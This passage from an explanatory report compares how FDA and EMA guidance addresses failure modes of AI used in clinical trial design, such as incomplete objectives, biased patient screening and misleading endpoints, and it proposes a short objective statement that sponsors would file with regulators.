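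The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because stating an objective takes much less work than validating a model. Regulators could ask for a one-page statement of the objective, constraints and known omissions for any AI that affects who enrols, where, or what the trial measures. They could require extensive testing only for systems that make these decisions on their own. Companies worried about revealing trade secrets could give the statement to the regulator in confidence, as they already do with much of a drug application.

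The table lists what each regulator asks for now. "AI draft" means FDA's 2025 guidance, and most of the entries are recommendations.

| Type of failure | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| The objective leaves out something patients need | The AI draft asks how the sponsor will use the model and which loss functions trained it, but not for the full objective | The protocol should assess how AI affects the trial's design and conduct, but EMA doesn't ask for the full objective |
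| The best of many candidate designs looks better than it is | Test data independent of the data that built the model | Robust estimates for planning later trials, with allowance for the number of comparisons |
| A score admits patients unlike the target population | Close scrutiny if the score alone decides and a mistake could do serious harm; separate advice on enrichment | Evidence that the model works in the target population, and possible inspection of the full model |
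| Record screening misses patients with thin records | Possibly outside the AI draft; otherwise, tests of staff and software together | The sponsor must make sure the tool is fit for purpose and limit bias |
| The fastest sites supply doubtful data | Possibly outside the AI draft, which has no test specific to sites | Good clinical practice applies, with no AI test specific to sites |
| The endpoint improves but patients do not | Comparison with a reference method, which doesn't show that the endpoint predicts benefit | A frozen model, tested on new data before use for the primary endpoint, which leaves the same gap |
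| Changing the odds of assignment creates a false benefit | The draft E20 guideline asks sponsors to control false positives and account for time trends | EMA treats AI that assigns treatment as a possible high patient risk, and E20 will also apply once final |
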